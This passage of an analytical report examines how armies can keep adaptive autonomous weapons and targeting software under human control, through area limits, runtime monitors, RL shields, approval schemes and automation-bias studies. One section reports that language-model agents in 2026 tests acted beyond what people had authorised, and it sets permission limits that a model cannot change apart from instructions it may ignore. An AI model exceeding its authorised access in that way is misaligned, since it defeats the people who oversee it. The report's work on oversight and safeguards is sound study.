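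An area limit holds only if the munition has its position right. The navigation software usually gets the position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake, and compares it with the boundary. Without the signals, the software must estimate the position from the munition's speed and heading, and the error grows over time. An estimate that drifts by 20 metres a minute will be 600 metres out after half an hour, which may be enough to bring a village into range. Designers can allow for this by drawing the boundary further in, or by making the munition abandon its search once it has lost the signal for, say, a minute. They could also have it navigate by matching camera images to a stored map. But if a learned model does the matching, the area limit becomes model-dependent as well, and an update could break it.

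The boundary has to apply to the target as well as the munition, because a camera near the edge of the square can pick up vehicles well outside it. Planners can also mark places inside the square, such as schools and hospitals, that the weapon must not attack. This no-strike list works independently of the recogniser, but it needs an up-to-date map. The outdated coordinates of the Iranian girls' school show that planners cannot assume they have one.

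The munition has only one warhead, which physically limits it to one engagement. A drone that carries several bombs needs a counter to enforce a cap, or a crew that loads fewer bombs. The cap applies to each weapon separately, so a commander who launches ten munitions has authorised up to ten attacks. The cap also does not limit the size of each explosion, so the scheme treats the weapon's effects separately.

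A limit on target type is much harder to enforce externally. An army can add criteria that retraining does not change, such as a vehicle's weight, speed or heat. Phalanx relies entirely on fixed criteria. A simple sensor on the munition could measure length and heat and overrule the recogniser when it labelled a small car as a tank, but not when it mislabelled a large tractor with a hot engine. No sensor can measure legal protection, which a person or object may gain or lose from one moment to the next. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think a technical description of the target is not enough on its own.

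The choice of target type can reduce this last problem. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying only civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This is much less likely to happen with a tank. The restriction had disappeared from the UN draft by July 2026, and the ICRC wanted states to put it back. The restriction would suit the munition well, although the army would still rely on the recogniser to enforce it.

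Learning also needs a limit. Engineers can store the recogniser's parameters in memory that nothing can overwrite during flight. They can also make the munition reject any version without a valid digital signature, a code that shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. Locking the mission parameters in the same way would go a long way towards meeting the requirement in the GGE on LAWS draft that the system cannot significantly modify them. These measures work whatever the model outputs, but they do not improve a new version. If the officer who holds the signing key approves the sixth recogniser without testing it, the munition will accept it. Locking parameters also does not prevent a system from changing through stored notes or instructions.

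### Counting the vehicles at risk

An external limit cannot make a recogniser more accurate, but it can reduce the number of chances the recogniser has to be wrong. A simple formula gives an idea of how much this helps:

expected wrongful engagements = civilian vehicles encountered × error rate per vehicle

Testers have to measure the error rate, which is the share of civilian vehicles that the recogniser would treat as targets. Suppose the rate is 0.002, the search area has 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and 40 more enter it every hour. In its usual 30-minute search of 25 square kilometres, the munition encounters 4 × 25 + 40 × 0.5 = 120 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 120 × 0.002 = 0.24, or roughly one for every four flights.

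The commander then reduces the search to a 2 km by 2 km square and 10 minutes. The perimeter shrinks from 20 km to 8 km, so 16 vehicles enter per hour instead of 40, if they enter evenly along it. The munition encounters 4 × 4 + 16 × 1/6 ≈ 18.7 vehicles, and the expected number falls to 0.037. The table also shows the effects of changing only the area or only the time, and of an update that raises the error rate to 0.02.

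| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful engagements, error rate 0.002 | Expected wrongful engagements, error rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km × 5 km, 30 minutes | 120 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 5 km × 5 km, 10 minutes | 106.7 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 2 km × 2 km, 30 minutes | 24 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 2 km × 2 km, 10 minutes | 18.7 | 0.037 | 0.37 |

The small search after the bad update is more dangerous than the large search before it, with 0.37 expected wrongful engagements compared with 0.24. The tighter limits cut the number of vehicles by a factor of about 6.4, but the update multiplied the errors by 10. A commander who knew about the limits but not the update would think the mission had become much safer. The limits are still worth having, because without them the update would have raised the expected number of wrongful engagements to 2.4.

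Most of the improvement comes from the smaller area, since most of the vehicles are already there when the search begins. The time limit would matter more beside a busy road.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The munition's camera covers the whole area, and the recogniser judges every civilian vehicle there once.
- Vehicles are spread evenly, and the same error rate applies to all of them.
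- There is no cap on engagements, so the munition can keep attacking.

The last assumption is false for this munition, which has one warhead. If the errors are independent and no real tank turns up first, the chance that a large search ends in a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰, or about 21%. After the bad update, it is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91%. That is terrible, but the one-attack cap still prevents the further wrongful attacks counted in the expected 2.4.

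Assuming a single error rate may be more dangerous, because the assumption is easy to overlook. If the recogniser nearly always mistakes one make of tractor for a tank, and farmers in this district drive that make, an average error rate from tests elsewhere will be far too low.

Smaller searches also find fewer tanks, so a commander may be tempted to launch more munitions. Covering the original square with 2 km by 2 km searches would take about six munitions instead of one. Together they would encounter about 117 civilian vehicles, which is almost all the original exposure. The tighter limit therefore protects people only if the commander has some reason to believe the tanks are in the smaller square.

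### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Engineers face a similar problem with aircraft and robots whose control software is too complicated to verify. One solution is runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor that engineers can verify watches the complicated controller and hands over to a safe fallback when necessary. It works as follows, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*:

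1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle.
3. If the vehicle would still be safe, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a simple backup controller takes over, or the monitor modifies the command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the simplest version, a switching rule. The vehicle follows the primary controller's command if its predicted state one time step ahead is in the safe set, and otherwise follows the backup controller's command.

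The safe set should include only states from which the system can still avoid a violation, not every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time. If its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*, its speed at a distance *d* from the wall must stay below √(2*ad*). Similarly, a munition that flies straight at the edge of its square and needs 150 metres to turn must begin turning at least 150 metres before the edge.

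The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked in real flight after the primary controller, in this case the pilot, had failed completely, though one incident does not establish a success rate.

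A major benefit for an army with weekly updates is that engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller and do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute. They also warn that the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the vehicle and fails if the real vehicle behaves very differently. A munition with a damaged wing might need 400 metres to turn, and its monitor would then act too late.

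Most earlier work focused on dangers to the vehicle, such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends runtime assurance to the mission by checking whether a high-level command would still let a car avoid restricted regions, reach its checkpoints and stay within its remaining budget. These checks are closer to what is needed to keep the munition within its square and its half-hour limit.

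A monitor can check only what it can measure without relying on the controller, such as position, speed and time. To enforce "armoured vehicles only", it would need its own way of recognising armoured vehicles. If it used another neural network for this, the army would have two models to test and no simple, verified monitor.

Weapons also lack an obvious safe fallback, whereas an F-16 can level its wings and climb. Hobbs and colleagues mention safe circling patterns for fixed-wing aircraft, but a munition can circle only until its fuel runs out, and then it has to come down somewhere with its warhead. A munition in the last second of a dive may have no fallback.

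### Shielding a system while it learns

Runtime assurance usually protects a system in operation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, as in the boat-racing game, adds the difficulty that some of the trials may be dangerous. A *shield* is a component that blocks dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers build one:

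1. They write down a safety rule, such as "never enter the lava".
2. They make a simplified model of the surroundings that keeps only the features relevant to the rule. For each action, the model gives the probability of every possible result.
3. A program calculates the risk of each action in each situation, meaning the probability of eventually breaking the rule even if every later action is the safest one available.
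4. The engineers choose the highest risk they will accept.
5. A pre-shield removes riskier actions from the list before the learning program chooses. A post-shield lets it choose freely and replaces a choice that is too risky.

If every available action is too risky, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

The calculation in the third step lets the shield act well before anything goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close.

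In one test, Pranger and Könighofer trained programs to cross a simple on-screen grid, where slippery tiles lay beside lava and each slippery step carried a 10% chance of sliding north or south. They compared shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1% with no shield, averaging five training runs for each. The shielded programs learned to reach the goal early in training and rarely ended up in the lava. The unshielded program also achieved a reasonable score but kept sliding into the lava throughout training, so a good score did not show that the program was safe.

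The test favored the shield because the software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model matched the game. An army would have to estimate its model from observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields designed for the worst case within a range of plausible probabilities met it, but rewards were lower when data were scarce, and with too few samples the researchers sometimes could not build one at all.

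Suppose, for example, that no gust blew a drone off course in 50 trial flights. The best single estimate of the probability of such a gust is zero, so a shield built on that estimate would not guard against them. But a standard 95% confidence interval of the type Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would include probabilities up to about 7%.

Even a cautious shield relies on its model of what can happen. The 2017 method guarantees safety only if the surroundings behave as the model allows. If something happens that the model rules out, the calculation counts it as a win for the system, because the method does not require the shield to work there. This convention is sensible for a water tank, where engineers know the greatest possible inflow, but less suited to war, where the enemy will look for something the model left out.

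Somebody also has to write a function that translates sensor readings into situations in the model. On the munition, a shield could block a turn out of the square because position and speed are fairly simple to translate. But to block an attack on an ambulance, it would rely on the recogniser to identify the vehicle. If the recogniser labels the ambulance as a tank, even a shield that works perfectly will allow the attack. The current tool is also restricted to small models, so it is far from being able to handle a town full of moving people.

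A shield has to stay in place after training. A program trained with a post-shield, which replaces unsafe actions after the program chooses them, may keep choosing them because it receives no penalty. If an army trained a drone this way and then removed the shield to make the software faster, the drone could take unsafe actions it had never learned to avoid.

### Limits for software agents

In tests in 2026, language-model agents acted beyond what people had authorised. The distinction between external and model-dependent limits is therefore just as important for decision-support software with no weapon attached. If a headquarters instructs an agent to search only approved databases, that limit is model-dependent, because the instruction is text that the model may not follow. The permissions on the agent's account are external limits. If they prevent the account from opening a database or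 sending a message to a firing unit, the model's output cannot change that.

A headquarters that uses an agent to draft strike options could give it read-only access to intelligence, cap the number of targets it can submit in an hour, and keep its instructions in a file the agent cannot edit. These limits can fail, for example, if a hurried administrator grants the agent more access than it needs. They also don't stop the agent from recommending the wrong building while staying within its permissions, so catching that error depends on the officer who reads the recommendation.

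## Deciding who judges what, and when

A munition can stay inside its permitted area and still hit a tractor, so however tight its limits are, an army must decide who judges each use of force, and when. An army can call almost any arrangement for human involvement "context-appropriate". The phrase is harder to abuse if the army first records the relevant facts about a mission, uses them to decide how humans will be involved, and accepts that those facts may rule out using the system.

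### Seven facts to establish first

States have already named many of these facts. At a UN consultation in May 2025, according to Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Ireland suggested that systems might need less direct control on the open sea than in towns, and wanted more human judgement where targets are hard to distinguish. France included the type of learning and the data among the relevant characteristics of a system. For an adaptive system, a usable list has seven entries:

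- Civilian presence: who is in the area now, and who could enter it before the attack is over?
- Target type: is the target military by nature, like a tank, or does its status depend on how people are using it?
- Reversibility: up to what moment can someone stop or undo the action?
- Time available: how long does a person have to decide, in seconds or in hours?
- Communications: will a link to that person work at that moment?
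- Known behaviour: how has the system performed in tests under similar conditions?
- Last change: has anyone altered the model, its instructions or its stored data since those tests?

The presence of civilians, targets whose status can change, and irreversible actions are reasons for a person to make the judgement close to the moment of attack. The ICRC (2019), drawing on experience with civilian autonomous systems, similarly concluded that more complex surroundings and tasks require more direct human control. A person can judge that late only if there is enough time and communications are working. How far people can rely on an earlier judgement depends on the system's test results and when it was last changed.

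*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes deeper human involvement for high-risk missions and more autonomy, with safeguards, for time-sensitive ones. This doesn't cover missions that are both, such as a search for moving tanks in a town. Lack of time makes judgement harder but no less necessary. If a mission needs a late judgement that nobody can make, the army should change the mission or use another weapon. Human Rights Watch similarly argued at the consultation that the level of human control should determine which contexts are appropriate, not the other way round.

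The answers also go out of date. Boardman and McNeish think armed forces will have to reassess human control during operations, partly because some systems adapt, and expect this to be difficult. A practical minimum is to go through the list again whenever any fact on it changes, including the last one.

### From the first requirement to the debrief

Designers often make the decision that matters most. If they leave out a radio link, nobody can call the munition back, and no commander can change that on the day of the attack. Boardman and McNeish want project teams to treat the loss of human involvement as a separate risk and review it as the design changes. Buyers can then write testable requirements, for example that a trained person must be able to restrict where and when the system operates and what it may do.

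Mission planning involves many more people. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how NATO chooses targets, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The alliance's council approves broad categories of targets, and the military process then has six phases:

1. The commander turns political aims into military tasks.
2. Staff analyse the enemy's systems, check the intelligence on possible targets, test those targets against the law and the commander's aims, and rank the ones that pass.
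3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

Ekelhof argues that people select targets in the second phase, before anyone has chosen a weapon, although most debate about autonomous weapons concerns the fifth. By one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting. A retrained analysis program can therefore affect most of the process without controlling a weapon.

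*Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) follows a mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot receives the coordinates and a damage estimate, flies to the release area and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. Satellite signals guide the bomb. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment, because intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined the target. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, and that asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question.

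The invented munition could pass through the same six phases, but the staff would have less to examine. They could approve a class of vehicles and a square, but not the specific vehicle that the munition attacks. They would have to estimate the damage without a fixed point of impact. The table shows how an army might divide the judgements and whether each still holds after an update.

| Stage | Who judges | What they judge | Does it hold for a new version? |
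|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and specialists in human factors | Which tasks the machine performs, and whether anyone can interrupt it | Usually, since retraining does not change the hardware |
| Procurement | Requirement writers, testers and lawyers | Whether the system meets its requirements and people can use it lawfully | Only if someone repeats the affected tests |
| Mission planning | Intelligence staff, planners and legal advisers | Whether the system suits these targets, this area and this period | Only if they planned with the version that will fly |
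| Activation | The commander | Whether the plan still fits the latest facts | Yes, if the commander knows the test results of the version on board |
| Engagement | An operator, if there is a link | Whether this object is a lawful target now | Yes, but the operator may not know the new version's habits |
| Review | Commanders, testers and the retraining team | Whether the system behaved as people expected | Only if the records show which version was on board |

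Retraining an analysis program can cast doubt on targets that staff have already approved. Suppose the program identifies a building as an ammunition depot, the staff approve it as a target, and engineers then retrain the program. The new version might no longer label the building as a depot, but nobody would know unless someone ran it on the old target list. NATO staff already recheck targets when the intelligence changes, and they could also recheck them when the software that produced the intelligence changes.

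### Approval and veto

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing, rather than by whether the person is in or on the loop. Involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a result without that person's contribution, and *corrective* if it produces one by default but the person can prevent or change it. An operator who must approve each attack has constitutive involvement, while one who has ten seconds to veto it has corrective involvement. If the operator faints, the first system does not attack and the second does, yet an older scale of automation lists the two as neighbouring levels.

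The same person can have both kinds of involvement in one mission. The commander's involvement in the launch is constitutive because the munition cannot fly until the commander orders it. In flight, the munition picks a vehicle without the commander, who can influence that choice only through mission parameters set beforehand. Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* involvement and treat it as a form of corrective involvement. Live monitoring and periodic review are other corrective forms. A review every Monday could make later flights safer, but only live monitoring could stop the munition when it is about to hit a tractor.

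Requiring approval does not guarantee better judgement. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may offer more protection than someone who approves everything. They also warn that people who help run a process may lack the distance to oversee it. One remedy is to have someone else look for patterns across many decisions.

Requiring an officer's approval still gives fairly good protection when the model changes between authorisation and use, because the new version cannot act alone. But the approval covers only the recommendation the officer saw. If an officer approves a strike at noon, engineers load a retrained model at one o'clock, and the program recalculates the aim point at two, the weapon will use an aim point the officer has never seen. The software should therefore tie each approval to a model version and cancel it when the version or the recommendation changes.

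A live veto still works after an update if the operator recognises that something is wrong. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to depend on a warning system's predictions. If engineers retrained that system, the doctor might still judge it by a sense of danger formed while using the old version. A drone operator could have the same difficulty. Anticipatory involvement is the most fragile, since people set the parameters according to how they expected the earlier version to behave.

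### Authorising actions in advance

The advance control directive is a more elaborate form of anticipatory involvement. Devitt proposed it for systems that people cannot usefully supervise in real time because they are too numerous, too fast, or so slow that nobody could keep concentrating. For example, a vehicle crossing the deep ocean might do nothing of interest for days.

Before a mission, a team that includes the commander, lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists works through possible situations in a simulator. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so people can think about each decision at a human pace. The commander then signs a directive that sets out, among other things, the authorised missions and their parameters, the expected terrain and weather, the legal obligations, the acceptable risks, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the system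 compares its situation with the scenarios in the directive and follows the instructions for the one that matches.

Devitt modelled her directive on a patient's advance care directive, but patients decide about their own bodies, while an army's directive authorises violence against other people. A doctor can also notice if the situation is not what the patient foresaw, whereas the machine itself determines which scenario applies. If the recogniser misclassifies a market as a vehicle park, the munition may follow the directive exactly and still attack the wrong place. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should record the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that a directive makes such a weapon acceptable.

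Devitt's suggested description of the system covers such things as weight, range, speed and sensors, but not the software version. A directive that a commander signed after simulations with the fifth version of the recogniser could therefore authorise an attack using the sixth. The obvious correction is to name the version, attach its test results and make the directive lapse when anyone changes the model.

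Devitt expects the commander who signs to know the system intimately, so with weekly updates the commander might have to return to the simulator every week. To save time, the army could automatically run the old scenarios with each new version and recall the commander only if the system acted differently in one of them. This would catch many changes, but not a new error in a situation that nobody had thought to simulate.

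### Three cases side by side

The table applies the seven facts to a ship's automatic gun, the invented munition, and an invented planning aid that proposes targets 12 hours before an air operation.

| | Ship defence against missiles | Loitering munition | Planning aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian presence | Usually low at sea, though other aircraft may pass | Uncertain, and changes during the search | Varies from target to target |
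| Target type | Incoming missiles | Armoured vehicles | Anything the staff ask about, including buildings |
| Reversibility | Crew can stop the gun, but not recall its shells | None after launch | Staff can withdraw a proposal until the strike |
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes before launch, none after | Hours |
| Communications | Operator is on board | No link after launch | Staff use the program directly |
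| Known behaviour | Fixed criteria and decades of use | Tests cover the first version only | Depends on the question, data and instructions |
| Last change | Crew adjust the settings | Up to a week ago | Possibly this morning |
| Suitable involvement | Captain activates the gun and the crew can stop it | Commander approves each launch, after a fresh check of the square and with test results for this version | Officers must approve every target after checking the evidence |

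On the ship, nobody has time to approve each shot, so the important judgements are whether to switch the gun on and with what settings. This is acceptable only because the gun attacks a narrow class of objects in places with few civilians. iPRAW, a panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, distinguishes this from returning fire at whoever launched the attack. The weapon may work in the same way, but someone has to understand the situation where the attack came from and make a legal judgement before it fires. If the navy replaced the gun's fixed criteria with a learned recogniser, the crew would still have only seconds, so they could not make up for skipped tests by watching more closely.

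The facts support a much narrower use of the munition than the army's current one. Scouts could check a small square just before launch, and the army could test each version before it left the rear base. Nobody could keep the check up to date over a town, so the army would need a weapon with a link or a different kind of attack there.

The planning aid is the most favourable case, but approval of its proposals can still come too late. Annett and Giordano warn that advisory systems begin to shape what people perceive before they deliberate. An officer who carefully examines five proposed targets cannot weigh a sixth option that the program left out. Someone therefore also has to judge the program's data, its instructions and the question it was given, and judge them again when they change. In an earlier article, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano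 would give systems more freedom to gather and sort intelligence than to designate targets, which would require immediate human approval. This division is sensible, although the sorting may already have determined which targets the officer considers.

### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose the army fits the munitions with a radio link and requires an operator to approve every dive. Twelve munitions are in the air, each asks for a decision every 5 minutes, and a decision takes 30 seconds. The work is

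12 × 0.5 minutes ÷ 5 minutes = 1.2 operators.

One operator cannot keep up, even working without a pause, because requests arrive at 2.4 a minute and the operator can answer only 2. After half an hour, 12 requests would be waiting. With six munitions, the work would take 60% of one operator's time, which seems comfortable.

That average assumes nothing about when the requests arrive. If they come at random and independently, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator turns to a request:

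wait = load × decision time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

At a load of 0.6, the wait is 0.6 × 30 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5 seconds. Increasing the number of munitions by 50%, from six to nine, raises the load to 0.9 and makes the wait six times as long, at 135 seconds.

Real requests would probably bunch together more than this, because munitions searching the same area may find the same column of vehicles. If all six send requests at once, the operator needs 3 minutes to answer them. In that time, a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 2 kilometres and may have driven into a village. The operator will also be under pressure to spend 10 seconds on each decision instead of 30. At the UN consultation, the Interagency Institute warned that human control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits. A burst of requests can exceed those limits for minutes at a time even when the average rate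 is manageable.

The army should therefore plan for the largest number of requests likely to arrive at once. If a vehicle typically stays in view for 90 seconds, one operator can answer three simultaneous requests in time, so six munitions need two operators, even though a single operator handling all six would be idle 40% of the time on average.

An update can also change the result of this calculation. Suppose the new recogniser scores more tractors above the threshold, and each munition now sends an approval request every 3 minutes. Six munitions would then take up all of one operator's time, even though the number of weapons and the speed of decisions had not changed. Testers should report how often a new version requests approval as well as how often it is wrong.

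The army also has to decide what the munition does if nobody answers a request for approval. If it keeps searching or aborts, an attack still requires the operator's approval, and overload leads only to missed targets. If it attacks after a time limit, the operator has only a veto, and the most attacks that nobody had judged would happen when operators were busiest.

### Judgement at planning or during the attack

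Live approval takes considerable staff and time, so many states and military lawyers argue that judgement at the planning stage can be enough. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that in many situations armies may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use each weapon. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that requiring an operator to authorise an attack may sacrifice one of the main benefits of autonomy, avoiding slow human decisions at that stage. The F-16 mission supports this view, since asking the pilot to judge the target through thick cloud would have added nothing to the planners' work.

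Human Rights Watch (2025) agrees that absolute human control is not required, but it wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly. It is also wary of relying on an off switch, which is useful only if the operator has time to press it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider the Dutch view, which places control at the planning stage, too permissive as a general rule. They blame the attempt to find one formula for every weapon and use.

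The F-16 example does not fully support relying on judgement at the planning stage, because the F-16's planners had examined a single fixed compound, while the munition's planners would know only a type of vehicle and a square. Sari (2026) notes that armies have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and that better AI and sensors are likely to extend their use to other targets and surroundings. Experience with planning-stage judgement therefore comes mostly from easier cases.

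Planning also depends on the system behaving as expected. The ICRC (August 2026) argued that the draft UN text's requirements for realistic testing, and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, were essential to meaningful human control. An army can partly meet this need by freezing the software from the start of planning until the mission ends, but changes in the surroundings can still affect how the system behaves.

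Judgement at the planning stage is enough if people have chosen the particular target or have just checked the area, if the attack will follow before the situation can change much, and if they know how the version on board behaves. Otherwise, someone must be able to act during the attack, with enough time and information to change its outcome. France similarly said at the consultation that control in the earlier phases was essential, but that some situations would require more direct control during use.

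Human Rights Watch doubts that such conditions will last, because weapons have tended to spread or be misused once developed. A commander who has used the munition safely in an empty valley may be tempted to try it near a town. The army would have to apply the test before each mission, since a weapon that passed in the valley could fail a few kilometres away.

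## Checking that people can judge what the software recommends

Officers may be unable to tell the planning aid's bad proposals from its good ones, even with full authority to refuse and hours to examine each target. Their approval is then a formality, even though the time for review makes this system look like the easiest of the three to supervise. A headquarters can rarely detect the problem from its own records, because it seldom learns for certain which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can test for it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

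### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice from software, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good advice because it comes from software.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with only 7 or 10 seconds and a partial view of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, a "team member" recommended an answer after participants had given theirs, and they could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser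 was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed over 25%. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they show who defers most readily but not how often deference causes a mistake.

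*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in those rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the survey group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

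The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These rates probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 524 trials in total, and the paper counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the software agreed with a cadet who was already right, where keeping the first answer doesn't indicate aversion.

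Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they could not assign people to West Point at random. The public also answered three years before the cadets did, when chatbots were not yet common. The study tested the cadets as students at a screen rather than as tired officers in a war.

People did far worse in an experiment that gave them no way to check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When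 the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task ambiguous and did not intend it to imitate real targeting.

The two experiments differ mainly in that the cadets could look at the wings and tail again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. In both, people committed to an answer before receiving advice, so this precaution is not enough on its own. An officer who can open the original images and intelligence reports is more like the cadets, while one who gets only a name and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants.

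A British team that included Dstl tested a task of intermediate difficulty. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong half the time. On average, people followed the guidance 30.3 of the 40 times it was correct and 17.3 of the 40 times it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% achieved without guidance in an earlier study. Attributing the guidance to an AI rather than a human made no significant difference. People who said they had always used the guidance were the least accurate.

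### Results that favour software and people together

Other experiments give armed forces good reasons to want these tools. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and several AI tools planned responses to simulated problems, such as a damaged air base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

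The comparison was hard on the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put participants under stress. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up and reformatted all the briefing data beforehand. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operations. More importantly for review, the experiment compared the software's plans with people's plans but did not measure whether an officer could pick out the 3% of the software's plans that would fail.

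In DASH 2, an earlier round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The solutions were about as accurate as those humans produced, but no staff could review them all at that pace.

Software can also compensate for tiredness. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, detection with automatic cues did not get worse as participants tired, although the cues did not improve the performance of alert participants. But tired participants became more confident about their false alarms, which could make those mistakes harder to correct.

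Some military users are openly sceptical of advice from machines. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 cadets received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot or a human over three months. Nobody in the robot group reported following the advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

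Ignoring correct software can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An army that counters automation bias by teaching officers to distrust every recommendation could cause more such accidents.

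### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The crew can leave most of the work to the computer or take a larger part in each engagement. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three American and British airmen.

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, according to the British accident summary described in The Register (2004). Both crew members died. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire. An American fighter, apparently the same F-16, responded to being tracked by a Patriot by bombing its radar. About a week later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant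 Nathan White, who was flying a Hornet back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

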